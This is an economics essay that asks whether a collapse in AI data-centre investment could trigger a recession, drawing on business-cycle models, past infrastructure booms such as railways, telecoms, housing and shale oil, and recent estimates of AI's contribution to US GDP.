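Paul Krugman, then at MIT, attacked the idea, which he called the hangover theory, in a 1998 Slate article that the Mises Institute excerpted at length. He agreed that building booms often end badly, but asked why that should pull down the whole economy. Every sale is also a purchase, so total spending equals total income. If people spend less on investment, they would seem to be spending more on consumption, and shops should be hiring as building sites close. If unemployment rises just because workers have to move out of a bloated industry, it should also have risen when they moved in, yet work is plentiful during booms. The theory also does not explain why nearly every industry shrinks in a recession.

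Krugman's own explanation was that recessions happen when a large part of the private sector tries to build up cash at the same time, and that the cure is for the central bank to supply more money. He argued that bad investments should be written off, but that this is no reason to leave good workers idle.

Garrison replied in *Paul Krugman on the Austrian Theory of the Business Cycle* that Krugman had misread the theory, which explains why certain booms cannot last but is not meant to explain how deep the following slump will be. Austrians blame the length of the Great Depression largely on later policy mistakes, such as tariffs and propping up prices and wages. This defence is reasonable, but it means the theory is little help in judging how much harm an AI bust would do. The theory also covers only booms set off by artificially cheap credit, so it would not apply if optimism about AI would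 have led to the same construction at normal interest rates.

Steve Waldman gave a better answer to Krugman on his blog, Interfluidity, in 2008, although he rejected the traditional Austrian story. In a boom, employers know where they want workers and hire them away from existing jobs, so hardly anyone is out of work in between. In a bust, employers know that house building needs fewer workers, but nobody knows which industry needs more, so workers have to wait while somebody finds out. Someone who left an ordinary job to wire data centres may be in the same position after a bust, because the old job has gone and no new industry is hiring.

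Waldman also asked why most industrial booms end without a recession. The music industry boomed when compact discs arrived in the 1980s, and its later decline did not cause mass unemployment. He thought the danger came when a country had put too much of its investment into one thing, as the United States had with housing. He offered this as an intuition, without data to test it. If he is right, the danger from an AI bust depends heavily on AI's share of American investment.

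### When interest rates cannot fall far enough

Rognlie and his co-authors used a model to answer Krugman's question more exactly. If people stop building houses, a fall in the interest rate normally leads them to spend the money on other things, because companies find that more projects are worth doing and households have less reason to postpone purchases. In the model, a recession follows only if the rate cannot fall enough.

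The model rests on some strong assumptions. Its economy has houses, other capital such as machines, and workers. Prices do not change, and the central bank cannot push the interest rate below zero, because people would rather hold cash than lend at a loss. The economy starts with more houses than people want. The cause of this excess is outside the model, but builders may, for instance, have believed a forecast that turned out wrong.

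The central bank can offset a small amount of overbuilding by cutting the interest rate, which raises other investment and consumption enough to keep output where it was. But even at a zero rate, companies will start only so many projects and households will bring forward only so much spending. If overbuilding exceeds a certain threshold, the rate reaches zero while total spending is still too low to employ everyone, and a recession begins. Any overbuilding beyond that makes the recession deeper.

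The slump then spreads to industries that did not overbuild. A manufacturer that expects fewer sales has less use for a new machine, even if it can borrow at an interest rate near zero, so business investment falls early in the recession. It recovers once companies expect better sales, while the industry that overbuilt stays weak. This would account for Krugman's point that all industries contract together, and it resembles what happened in the United States after 2008.

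When Rognlie and colleagues put numbers on the housing bust, the size of the overhang mattered less than the conditions it met. They took an estimate that America had 3.4 million surplus homes in 2007, worth about $480 billion, or 4% of a year's output on their measure, which is narrower than GDP. They then ran the model three ways:

| What hits the economy | Effect of the surplus homes |
|---|---|
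| Surplus homes only | The interest rate falls by 0.2 percentage points and there is no recession |
| Surplus homes, after a rise in investors' demand for safety has taken rates close to zero | Output is about 2% lower in the first two years, and the total loss is about 5.3% of a year's output |
| The same, with households also cutting their debts | Output is again about 2% lower at first, and the total loss is about 4.7% of a year's output |

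In the second case, the rise in investors' demand for safety used up the central bank's room to respond but did not lower output by itself. The surplus homes then caused a lasting loss of output. After allowing for wear, the surplus removes house building worth about 3.5% of a year's output. The model's multiplier is about 1.5, meaning that each lost dollar of spending reduces output by $1.50 once the people who would have earned it cut back too. The total loss is therefore about 5.2% of a year's output.

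These results show that overbuilding could have contributed to the Great Recession, but they do not prove that it did. The researchers chose the other shocks to suit that period, and the model still predicts a faster recovery in business investment than the one that took place. The model also suggests that a surplus of homes alone, even one worth 4% of output, would do little harm if the central bank could act freely, so overbuilding need not end in recession.

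A central bank may be unable or unwilling to cut interest rates even when they are well above zero. A country with a fixed exchange rate has to follow another country's interest rates, and a member of the eurozone cannot set its own. The gold standard constrained central banks in the nineteenth century. A central bank facing high inflation might also be unwilling to cut.

An extension of the model suggests that overbuilding long-lived assets, such as houses or railways, is more dangerous than overbuilding short-lived ones, such as chips, because wear removes less of the surplus. But in the basic model, the whole surplus clears in a single period of several years, however durable the asset, whereas real owners cannot turn a half-empty building back into money. In the capacity example, surplus chips removed $72 billion of spending within two years, while surplus long-lived assets removed a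 similar amount over twenty. A central bank might find it easier to offset a loss of $4 billion a year than a sudden loss of $40 billion. So a glut of chips could bring a sharper slump than the model implies, though also a shorter one.

### When people save because they fear for their jobs

Prices adjust slowly in the real world, but even perfectly flexible prices might not prevent a recession. In *Reconciling Hayek's and Keynes' views of recessions*, Beaudry, Galizia and Portier (2014) found that too much capital could cause unemployment even in a model with flexible prices. In that model, workers and employers cannot always find each other, and workers cannot insure themselves against losing their jobs.

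In their model, each household sends one member to buy clothes and another to look for work. The shopper must decide how much to spend before knowing whether the other has found a job, and ending up in debt is costly. If households already own plenty of clothes, they sensibly buy fewer new ones. Shops then need fewer workers, so each household is more likely to go without a wage. Shoppers cut back further to be safe, and hiring falls again.

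In the paper's illustrative example, if each household starts with 0.48 units of clothes, it buys 0.71 more and everyone has work. If it starts with 0.70 units, it buys only 0.33 more and over half of the workers are unemployed. The household then ends up with 1.03 units instead of 1.19, despite starting with more. These numbers are far too extreme to describe a real recession, but they show that having more of something can leave people worse off if it makes them afraid to spend.

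The paper mostly deals with things that households own and use, such as clothes or houses, and treats productive capital as an extension, so its argument fits data-centre chips less closely. The part about fear of losing a job would still apply to anyone whose work depended on the building boom, and to people elsewhere who saw the layoffs.

The two models lead to different policy advice. In Rognlie and colleagues' model, a central bank with room to cut interest rates can prevent the recession. In Beaudry and colleagues' model, prices are already free to adjust, so cutting rates may help very little. Government spending does help, because it gives people work and makes them less afraid. But, as Hayek argued, it also delays the recovery, because the surplus is used up more slowly. Even so, some stimulus can be worthwhile in this model.

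### What decides whether the slump spreads

The damage would depend first on how far building fell, because a central bank can offset a small fall but may run out of room to cut interest rates in a large one. The direct loss of output depends on the fall in spending on domestic goods and services. If American builders cut their spending by 1% of GDP and half of that had gone on imported hardware, American output would fall by 0.5% at first. With a multiplier of 1.5, the loss would be about 0.75%. Chip factories abroad would bear much of the cut in imports.

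A manageable fall in building can turn into a recession if other troubles hit at the same time. In Rognlie and colleagues' calculations, the same surplus of houses was harmless in one setting but caused a loss of about 5% of a year's output in another. A collapse in data-centre building would therefore be much easier to absorb on its own than alongside a stock-market crash, a banking problem or inflation that kept interest rates high. Bad news about AI revenue could both end the building and cause the fall in share prices.

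Rognlie and colleagues found that in a deep enough recession it can make sense for governments to subsidise more building even in the industry that overbuilt, because workers are idle and what they build, such as a house, will be useful eventually. That argument is stronger for power lines and buildings than for chips, which would be out of date by the time anyone needed them. The same model also supports slowing the building beforehand, even if a recession is only a possibility.

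A fall in AI share prices need not reverse the investment made during the boom. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) presents a model in which optimism about AI leads investors to build more capital than they otherwise would. The extra capital shifts income towards its owners, who save a lot, and over time their saving pushes interest rates down. Low rates then make it worth keeping the larger stock of capital, even after the optimism has gone. If investors lose faith before enough capital is in place, the economy returns to where it began. If they lose faith later, share prices fall but the capital remains, and workers end up with higher wages than before.

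Caballero shows that such a good outcome is possible, but investors in 2026 cannot use the model to tell which side of the threshold they are on. The model also describes a lasting change in how much capital investors are willing to maintain. Chips wear out within years, so owners would have to keep replacing them after share prices fell, and heavily indebted owners might be unable to.

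## What happened after earlier infrastructure booms?

When a building boom ends, lower interest rates may offset the loss of spending, or a long slump may follow. *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026) says that the Bank for International Settlements compared AI investment with the railway mania and the dotcom crash in its 2026 annual report. Britain's economy recovered while railway building was still collapsing, and the dotcom crash led to one of the mildest American recessions on record. The end of the American housing boom did far more damage, while a collapse in oil drilling in 2015 brought no recession. Who had lent the money and what else was going wrong at the time explain these differences better than the size of the boom does.

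### Britain's railway mania

British railway companies raised money in the 1840s mostly by selling shares to private individuals. A buyer paid a small deposit, perhaps £1 on a £20 share, and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it. Britain already had about 2,000 miles of line. Parliament approved about 8,000 more, and companies built roughly half of those, according to Odlyzko (2012) in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*.

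British railway share prices peaked in mid-1845, but companies kept calling in money from shareholders, and construction spending rose for another two years, reaching £43.9 million, or 7.3% of GDP, in 1847 (Odlyzko 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*). Some companies went on building even after their shareholders had lost hope, because a finished line would at least earn a little.

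British railway revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850, from £6.1 million to £12.7 million, as passenger and freight traffic grew. But the network grew to 2.7 times its 1845 length, so revenue per mile fell by 27% in the three years to 1848 and did not regain its 1845 level until 1856. The lines also cost more than planned to build and run. Investors had hoped for dividends of 10% a year and got about 2.8% on average between 1849 and 1858, slightly less than government bonds had paid. Charlotte Brontë's railway shares, which had once reached £120, were priced at £20 in late 1849.

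Railway investment fell by 77% between 1847 and 1851, removing spending worth more than 5% of GDP. A financial panic broke out in 1847, and Odlyzko classes 1848 and part of 1849 as a depression. By 1850 the country was prosperous again, although railway investment was 70% below its peak and still falling. GDP in money terms was 12% lower than in 1847, but consumer prices had fallen by 28%, so people were almost certainly producing and buying more.

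It is hard to say how much of the downturn came from the railways, because Britain still grew most of its own food and a bad harvest could cause a slump on its own. But the figures do show that a very large building boom could collapse and ruin many shareholders without holding the economy down for long.

### American railways before 1873

American railway companies relied much more on bonds, many of which they sold in Europe. Between the end of the Civil War in 1865 and the panic of 1873, they roughly doubled the country's track, from about 35,000 miles to 70,000. Many lines ran through sparsely settled land and earned too little to cover interest, so the companies that owned them depended on selling more bonds, which made them Ponzi borrowers in Minsky's terms.

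Jay Cooke's bank was selling bonds for the Northern Pacific, a line to the west coast. When buyers became scarce, the bank lent the railway its own money and failed in September 1873. More than a hundred railways went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed, according to *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026). Companies built more than 7,000 miles of track in the best year of the boom, but fewer than 2,000 in 1875.

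Tiarsmith blames Cooke's failure for the whole sequence, but a crash in Vienna that May had already made European investors wary. The depression's length is also disputed. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose committee dates American recessions, puts its end in 1879, while the economist Joseph Davis, using an index of industrial production, puts it in 1875. Prices fell throughout the decade, which increased the real burden of debt and made the period feel worse than one would expect from the output figures.

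### Fibre for traffic that did not come

Commentators most often compare the AI boom with the American telecoms boom of 1996 to 2002, when companies also built capacity for a new technology they expected to grow. A 1996 law opened telephone markets to new competitors just as households were connecting to the internet. Dozens of companies laid optical fibre (thin strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light), often along the same routes between cities.

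Telecom companies greatly overestimated how fast internet traffic was growing. Managers at WorldCom, which ran a large part of the internet's long-distance network, told audiences that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratory, checked the available data in 1998 and found that it was doubling about once a year. Traffic had grown as fast as WorldCom claimed for a short time in 1995 and 1996, when ordinary people first came online, but the industry kept quoting the figure long after growth had slowed.

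The two rates give very different plans. Over four years, or 1,460 days:

Doubling every 100 days: 2^14.6 ≈ 25,000 times as much traffic  
Doubling every year: 2^4 = 16 times as much traffic

So a forecast about a technology that doubles every year can be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. Better equipment made the fibre glut worse. In the mid-1990s, a strand of fibre typically carried one signal at 2.5 gigabits a second. By 2000, engineers could send 80 signals down the same strand in different colours of light, each at 10 gigabits a second, for 320 times the capacity. Companies that had dug trenches to meet demand could have met it by replacing the equipment at each end of their existing fibre.

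In 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that only 2.7% of the installed fibre was in use. This figure, the best known from the telecoms bust, overstates the waste. Digging the trench is the expensive part and extra strands cost little, so it made sense to lay far more fibre than was needed immediately. But even the fibre in use earned much less than planned, because too many companies were selling capacity on the same routes and prices collapsed. Odlyzko estimates that the new long-distance networks cost about $100 billion, roughly 1% of annual US GDP.

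### Loans to customers, and WorldCom

The new carriers bought much of their equipment with money from the companies that sold it. By 2000 Lucent, then the largest American maker of telecoms equipment, had promised its customers roughly $8 billion in loans and guarantees. If a carrier bought $100 million of switches with a Lucent loan, Lucent recorded $100 million of sales at once but would be repaid only if the carrier succeeded. Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a carrier that offered wireless connections to office buildings. When Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, Lucent lost a customer that owed it about $700 million.

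Carriers also made demand look stronger by trading with each other. Two companies with idle lines could sell each other equal amounts of capacity, and each would book the sale as revenue and the purchase as an asset, even though neither had gained a new customer. Qwest and Global Crossing both did this, and Qwest later had to correct its accounts.

WorldCom paid other carriers to use their lines, an ordinary running cost, but recorded part of those payments as capital spending, which inflated its reported quarterly profits. The company admitted to $3.8 billion of false entries in June 2002, and the total later came to about $11 billion. It filed for bankruptcy that July with more than $100 billion of assets on its books. This was the largest American bankruptcy until Lehman Brothers failed in 2008.

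Fraud hid the glut for a while but did not cause it. Investors saw WorldCom's reported profits, concluded that long-distance data could make money, and kept financing its competitors.

### Why the 2001 recession was mild

American telecom carriers roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003. Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate in July 2002 that the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and about $2 trillion of market value, and that it owed close to $1 trillion, much of which it would never repay.

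The 2001 recession lasted only from March to November, and GDP fell by well under 1%. Unemployment rose from 4.3% to 5.5% in that time and kept rising until it reached 6.3% in mid-2003, so the recovery was weak even though the recession was mild. The September 11 attacks and falling technology share prices also hurt the economy, so the telecoms bust may have caused only part of this damage.

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had plenty of room to cut interest rates, and lowered its rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. Households took out cheaper mortgages and kept spending, and house building kept growing. This roughly matches Rognlie and colleagues' model, in which a country can absorb overbuilding when rates are free to fall. The lower rates cushioned the bust, but they may also have contributed to the housing boom that followed.

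The losses also fell on investors and lenders who could bear them. Shareholders lost the most, and few of them had borrowed to buy their shares. Pension funds, insurers and mutual funds held many of the bonds. Banks had also lent to telecoms companies, but the large banks stayed solvent and kept lending to other borrowers.

The fibre was eventually used. Buyers bought networks from bankrupt companies for a fraction of what they had cost. Two years after Global Crossing listed more than $20 billion of assets in its bankruptcy filing, a Singaporean company owned 61.5% of it, having paid $250 million. Because the new owners had so little to recover, they could charge low prices. Online video needed cheap long-distance capacity, and YouTube started in 2005. Fibre can stay in the ground unused for decades until there is traffic for it.

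Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, sees the same outcome in railways, electricity and telecoms: investors lost money and society kept the infrastructure. That is some comfort, but society might have got the same infrastructure for less money. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, put the optimistic account of Britain's railway boom to Odlyzko and to William Quinn and John Turner, who wrote a history of financial bubbles, and none of them was very convinced.

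### Houses and oil wells

Spending on building and improving American homes peaked at about 6.7% of GDP in 2005 and early 2006, making the housing boom nearly as large at its height as Britain's railway mania. Households borrowed to pay for this, and their mortgage debt doubled between 2001 and 2007. Builders started two million homes in 2005 but about 550,000 in 2009, by which time spending had fallen to about 2.5% of GDP.

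US house building began to fall in early 2006, nearly two years before the recession started. Over that time it shrank by about a third, but lenders were still lending and the rest of the economy made up the difference. The worst came in 2008, when banks with very little capital took losses on mortgages, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate hit zero that December. GDP fell by about 4% and unemployment reached 10%.

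American companies that extracted oil by fracturing shale rock paid for thousands of wells with bank loans and high-yield bonds, which carry a greater risk of default. Investment in oil and gas wells and their equipment came to roughly 1% of US GDP in 2014. Oil then fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, because world supply had outgrown demand. Companies idled about four fifths of their oil rigs. The law firm Haynes and Boone counted 114 bankruptcies among North American oil and gas producers in 2015 and 2016.

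The US economy as a whole kept growing, and unemployment fell below 5%. Christiane Baumeister and Lutz Kilian (2016), in *Lower Oil Prices and the U.S. Economy*, estimated that cheaper oil had added about 0.9 percentage points to growth by March 2016, as drivers and businesses outside the oil industry spent their fuel savings. The collapse in oil investment cancelled nearly all of this gain.

The oil boom relied on borrowed money and was followed by a sharp fall in investment, two of the links in the boom-and-bust argument. But the boom was small, and the low oil price that ruined the drillers helped everybody else. A glut of computing would also make AI cheaper for its users. However, households spend much less on AI than on petrol, so most of the saving would go to businesses, which might be slower to spend it.

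The shares in the table give only a rough ranking of the five booms, because the figure for American railways is an average over 20 to 25 years, the figure for telecoms is an average over the boom, and the other three are peaks.

| Boom | Investment, share of GDP | Who paid | How far use or revenue fell short | Investment afterwards | Economy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | 7.3% in 1847 | Individual shareholders | Revenue per mile down 27% in three years | Down 77% in four years | Depression in 1848–49, prosperity by 1850 |
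| American railways, to 1873 | 2.2–2.4% on average | Bondholders, many of them European | Many lines could not cover their interest | Track building down by more than 70% | Depression of two to five years or more |
| American telecoms, 1996–2002 | About 1% on average | Shareholders, bondholders and equipment makers | About 3% of fibre in use in 2002 | Roughly halved in three years | Mild recession, slow recovery |
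| American housing, to 2008 | 6.7% in 2005–06 | Mortgage borrowers, through thinly capitalised lenders | About 3.4 million surplus homes | Share of GDP down by more than 60% | GDP down 4%, unemployment 10% |
| American shale oil, 2014–16 | About 1% in 2014 | Banks and high-yield bondholders | Price down by more than 70%; people kept using the oil | Oil rigs down by about four fifths | No recession |

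### Does borrowing make the difference?

Housing and the American railways had the most debt and the worst aftermath. But five famous episodes are too few to prove that more debt leads to a worse aftermath, and several had other troubles at the same time. Economists have tested the link on much longer records.

In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied share and house prices in 17 rich countries over about 140 years. They counted a bubble when prices rose far above their trend and then fell by at least 15% within three years. They then compared output per head in the recessions that followed bubbles with and without unusually fast growth in lending. Bubbles without a lending boom did fairly little lasting harm. Those with one made a financial crisis more likely and were followed by deeper recessions and slower recoveries. House-price bubbles with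 a lending boom were the most damaging.

Schularick and Taylor had already estimated the effect of lending on its own, in *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (2012), using 14 countries from 1870 to 2008. In an average year just under 4% of these countries had a financial crisis. Where lending over the previous five years had grown faster than usual by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the chance of a crisis went up by about 2.8 percentage points:

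4% + 2.8% ≈ 7% a year

That is a large relative increase, but most lending booms still do not end in a crisis in any given year. The researchers measured bank lending to the whole private sector. Much of the debt behind AI comes from bonds and private funds instead, so such a measure could miss much of it. *Leveraged Bubbles* also deals with prices, and a country can have a share-price bubble without building anything.

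The type of borrower also matters. Karsten Müller and Emil Verner (2024), in *Credit Allocation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, built a database of lending by industry for 117 countries, going back to 1940 for some. They compared industries whose products cross borders, such as manufacturing, with those that mostly serve local customers, such as construction, property and shops. Rapid growth in lending to local industries tended to precede slower economic growth and financial crises. Rapid growth in lending to exporters and their competitors tended to precede steady growth in output and productivity, without a higher risk of crisis. They also found that firms in the local industries were smaller, borrowed more against property and defaulted more often in a crisis.

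AI data centres share features with both groups. They resemble the safer group in that they can sell computing to customers on another continent, and their largest builders are among the richest companies in the world. But Müller and Verner classify communications with the local industries, and a developer who borrows against a half-built data centre closely resembles any other property developer. On this evidence, a loan to Alphabet and a loan to a site developer in Texas carry quite different risks for the economy, even if both pay for the same kind of building.

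### Booms that nobody calls bubbles

The list of past bubbles is a biased sample of building booms, because people remember booms that did not end badly as progress and leave them off the list. Looking only at the bubbles therefore makes it seem that building booms always collapse.

Britain had an earlier railway boom in the 1830s, about half the size of the famous one of the 1840s. Share prices fell after the first excitement, but companies went on building and the lines made money. By 1843 and 1844, investors from the mid-1830s had earned more than government bonds would have paid. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) describes a wildly speculative boom that rewarded its investors, which he believes may be the only one of its size to do so. He complains that Walter Bagehot, Joseph Schumpeter and other famous economists wrote only about its early collapse.

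The profits from the 1830s were the main reason investors in the 1840s expected to earn 10%. A boom that pays off can make the next one larger and worse, and this could happen with AI if data centres built in 2024 turn out to have been excellent investments.

Electrification was a clearer success. American utilities spent heavily on power stations and lines in the first decades of the twentieth century, and demand for electricity grew enough to use them. Few people call it a bubble, but some investors lost everything. Samuel Insull controlled dozens of utilities through layers of holding companies, each of which had borrowed against shares in the one below. The structure collapsed in 1932, but the power stations kept running.

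Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing cases before they know how they ended. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You did this for share prices in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), which *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* relies on. They found 40 occasions since the 1920s when an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years, both outright and relative to the market. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years, but average returns after a run-up were not unusually low. Nobody seems to have made a similar list of construction booms that includes every boom regardless of how it ended. Without one, researchers can study how building booms go wrong but cannot estimate from history how likely the next one is to do so.

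### How large is the AI boom by comparison?

Estimates of AI investment as a share of GDP differ so much that they support opposite conclusions. The most widely quoted comparison comes from Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia. He published a first draft of his paper, *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), in March. The September draft raised the AI figure, partly because the total now included money spent before 2032 on projects that would open later. *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%* (许), a Chinese news article about the paper, gives the September figures for past booms.

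| Average yearly investment, share of American GDP | March draft | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.2% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | 0.5% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | 1.1% (1950s) |
| Telecoms and fibre | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.1% |
| AI data centres, projected (2025–2032) | 2.8% | 3.6% |

Between the two drafts, six months apart, electrification's share fell by more than half and telecoms' share rose by more than a third, so the historical comparison clearly depends on which years and kinds of spending one counts. AI ranks first in both drafts.

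The length of the period also favours AI. Van Nieuwerburgh averages AI over eight years and the railways over 20 or more, and a long window dilutes the peak. Odlyzko's British figures show how much this matters:

Peak year, 1847: 7.3% of GDP  
Best eight years, 1845–1852: 3.9%  
Twenty years, 1840–1859: 2.3%

Over eight years, Britain's railway mania was slightly larger than the projected AI boom. American railways would probably also look larger counting only their eight busiest years.

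A more basic problem is that the AI figure, unlike the railway figure, is a forecast. It depends on builders completing 183 gigawatts of data centres in the United States by 2032 and spending $10.3 trillion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35% of the planned American pipeline is credible. If spending fell to 35% of the forecast, it would average about 1.3% of GDP, a little above the telecoms boom. This is only a rough guide because the two estimates do not cover exactly the same projects, but it shows how much of AI's lead over the railways depends on construction that has not happened.

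Estimates of current spending are lower. Liaquat Ahamed, a historian of finance, wrote in Fortune (2026) that the five largest technology companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and some start-ups would spend $800 billion to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, or 2 to 3% of American GDP. Some of their data centres are abroad, so that percentage probably overstates spending inside the United States.

The Federal Reserve was more cautious in its Financial Stability Report of November 2026. Based on companies' cash capital spending, it judged that the pace of this boom might soon pass that of the 1990s telecoms boom, according to another Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美联储重磅报告：“AI热”正推高资产估值* (2026). The Fed was looking at money companies were already spending, while Van Nieuwerburgh's claim that AI will be three times as large as telecoms included six more years of planned spending.

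Shares of GDP don't show how a boom is financed, and the financing of the AI boom is changing. In 2020 the five largest builders (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had combined capital spending of about $97 billion. By 2025 their yearly total had passed $400 billion, which they could still cover with cash from their businesses. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time. The boom was at first financed by the builders and their shareholders, as Britain's railways were, but it is moving towards the bonds and loans that financed America's railways.

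## How much of today's growth comes from building data centres?

By the third quarter of 2026, Americans were spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them. That was 2.5% of GDP, a larger share than the telecoms boom reached. This spending has added much less to American output, because most of the money buys imported equipment. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates the gain from building data centres at only about 0.3% of GDP.

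### Where $100 billion of spending goes

GDP excludes imports, so spending on data centres raises it only through American work and materials. Furman assumes that imports make up about 90% of spending on computers, 80% of spending on communications equipment and 10% of spending on construction, or 75% overall. The table applies these shares to $100 billion of spending. The split between the three categories is illustrative and gives an overall import share close to Furman's 75%.

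| $ billion | Spending | Imports | Added to American GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 70 | 63 | 7 |
| Communications equipment | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Construction | 17 | 2 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 25 |

Construction accounts for a sixth of the spending on data centres but three fifths of the resulting gain in GDP. Judging by the trade data, Furman thinks the true import share could be above 75%, which would make the gain smaller. The gain could also be larger. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may miss some of the income that American companies earn on hardware made abroad.

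### What building added in 2025, and what finished data centres could add

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that all American investment in information-processing equipment and software, minus imports of technology products, added about 0.3 percentage points to annualised growth in the first quarter of 2025, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Without subtracting imports, the first-quarter contribution was more than 1 point. They put the net contribution at around 20% of growth over the nine months, though their quarterly figures give about 15%. Household spending contributed much more in the second and third quarters, at 1.7 and 2.4 points.

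They also measured the technology industries by value added, which is the value of an industry's output minus what it pays other industries for inputs. By this measure, the technology industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, about 40% of growth in that half-year. The figure is higher partly because it includes the sale of computing services as well as the building of capacity. It also includes a lot of ordinary IT work unrelated to AI.

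Finished data centres could add more to GDP than building them does, because most of what the centres sell is produced in the United States. Carpinelli and colleagues reason that new data centres run at close to full capacity, that a rack earns back its cost in about a year, and that households, foreign customers and AI labs buy much of the output. A year's sales would then be about as large as the original spending, and much of those sales would count directly in GDP.

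The assumption of a one-year payback is almost certainly too optimistic, and less of the computing will count directly towards GDP as ordinary businesses make up more of the customers. Exports of computer services, which include cloud services, grew 11% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, while large technology companies raised their capital spending by roughly half.

### How Furman got 0.3% and 0.6%

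Furman used FRB/US, a 284-equation model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff have used since 1996. Furman explains in *What If?* that the method is to adjust the model until it reproduces what actually happened, then change one input, in this case data-centre spending, and run it again. Companies would have bought some computers anyway, so Furman counted only spending above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

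Imports accounted for about 1 percentage point of that, which left 0.3. In the model, the people who earned this money spent some of it, but the Fed also set higher interest rates in response to the stronger economy, which held back other spending. These effects roughly cancelled out, leaving GDP about 0.3% higher and unemployment about 0.1 percentage points lower.

The second estimate, 0.6%, adds the rise in share prices. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT appeared. People whose shares have gained value tend to spend more, which economists call the wealth effect. Furman modelled the gain as a rise in the company earnings that investors expect. In this estimate, the boom lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points and raised the Fed's interest rate by about 0.35 percentage points.

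Goldman Sachs reached a similar figure for the wealth effect, estimating that gains in AI shares had added 0.4 points to the growth of consumer spending over the past year, worth 0.25% of GDP (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). Wages alone cannot explain the strength of consumption. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, calculates that total wages rose only 0.6% after inflation over the year, while consumption grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter. Baker infers that richer households were spending their stock gains, though some people were also drawing on savings.

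About half of the boom's effect on GDP therefore depends on share prices, which can fall much faster than companies can cancel building projects. Furman's model may understate both halves. He says it tends to show small responses, partly because its estimates come from calm periods, and it handles the financial system poorly. The model also leaves out any productivity gains from using AI.

### Why other estimates are several times larger

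Furman had earlier calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in American demand in the first half of 2025. J.P. Morgan estimated that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.1 percentage points to growth. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment added about 1.3 points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026), which does not explain the method.

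| Estimate | Period | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman's earlier figure | First half of 2025 | 92% of the increase in demand | All equipment and software, with imports left in |
| J.P. Morgan | 2025 | 1.1 points of growth | AI capital spending, apparently with imports left in |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.2 to 0.6 points of growth | All equipment and software, minus technology imports |
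| Slok | Recent growth, as of November 2026 | 1.3 points of growth | AI-related investment, method not given |
| Furman's newer figure | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | GDP 0.3% higher | Data-centre spending above trend, minus imports |

Subtracting imports changes the estimates most. The investment bank Evercore ISI found that AI investment supplied 70% of growth in the first half of 2025 before subtracting imports, but its result after subtracting them was similar to Carpinelli and colleagues'. Software also matters, because Americans write most of it and companies spend about three times as much on it as on computers. Furman's newer figure excludes software, while Carpinelli and colleagues include all of it, from AI models to payroll programs.

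The newer Furman figure, 0.3%, is also a change in the level of GDP over nine quarters, which averages a little over 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. The other figures are growth rates for a quarter or two when investment was rising especially fast.

Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to add 0.6 percentage points to GDP growth in 2027 counting semiconductors, or 0.2 points without them, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). Goldman thinks the official figures undercount investment in semiconductors. If statisticians subtract an imported chip from GDP but do not record the company's purchase as investment, they understate GDP. The published figures may therefore show a contribution closer to 0.2 points when the true one is closer to 0.6.

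### The third quarter of 2026

In *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the US Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of third-quarter growth to an annual rate of 4.3%, from a first estimate of 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to investment in AI and software and to consumer spending.

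The first estimate showed business investment rising at a 12.7% rate, information-processing equipment at 37.4% and software at 9.6%, as Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported. If the equipment was worth about 2.5% of GDP and all business investment about 14%, their contributions to GDP growth were roughly:

Equipment: 2.5% × 37.4% ≈ 0.9 points  
All business investment: 14% × 12.7% ≈ 1.8 points

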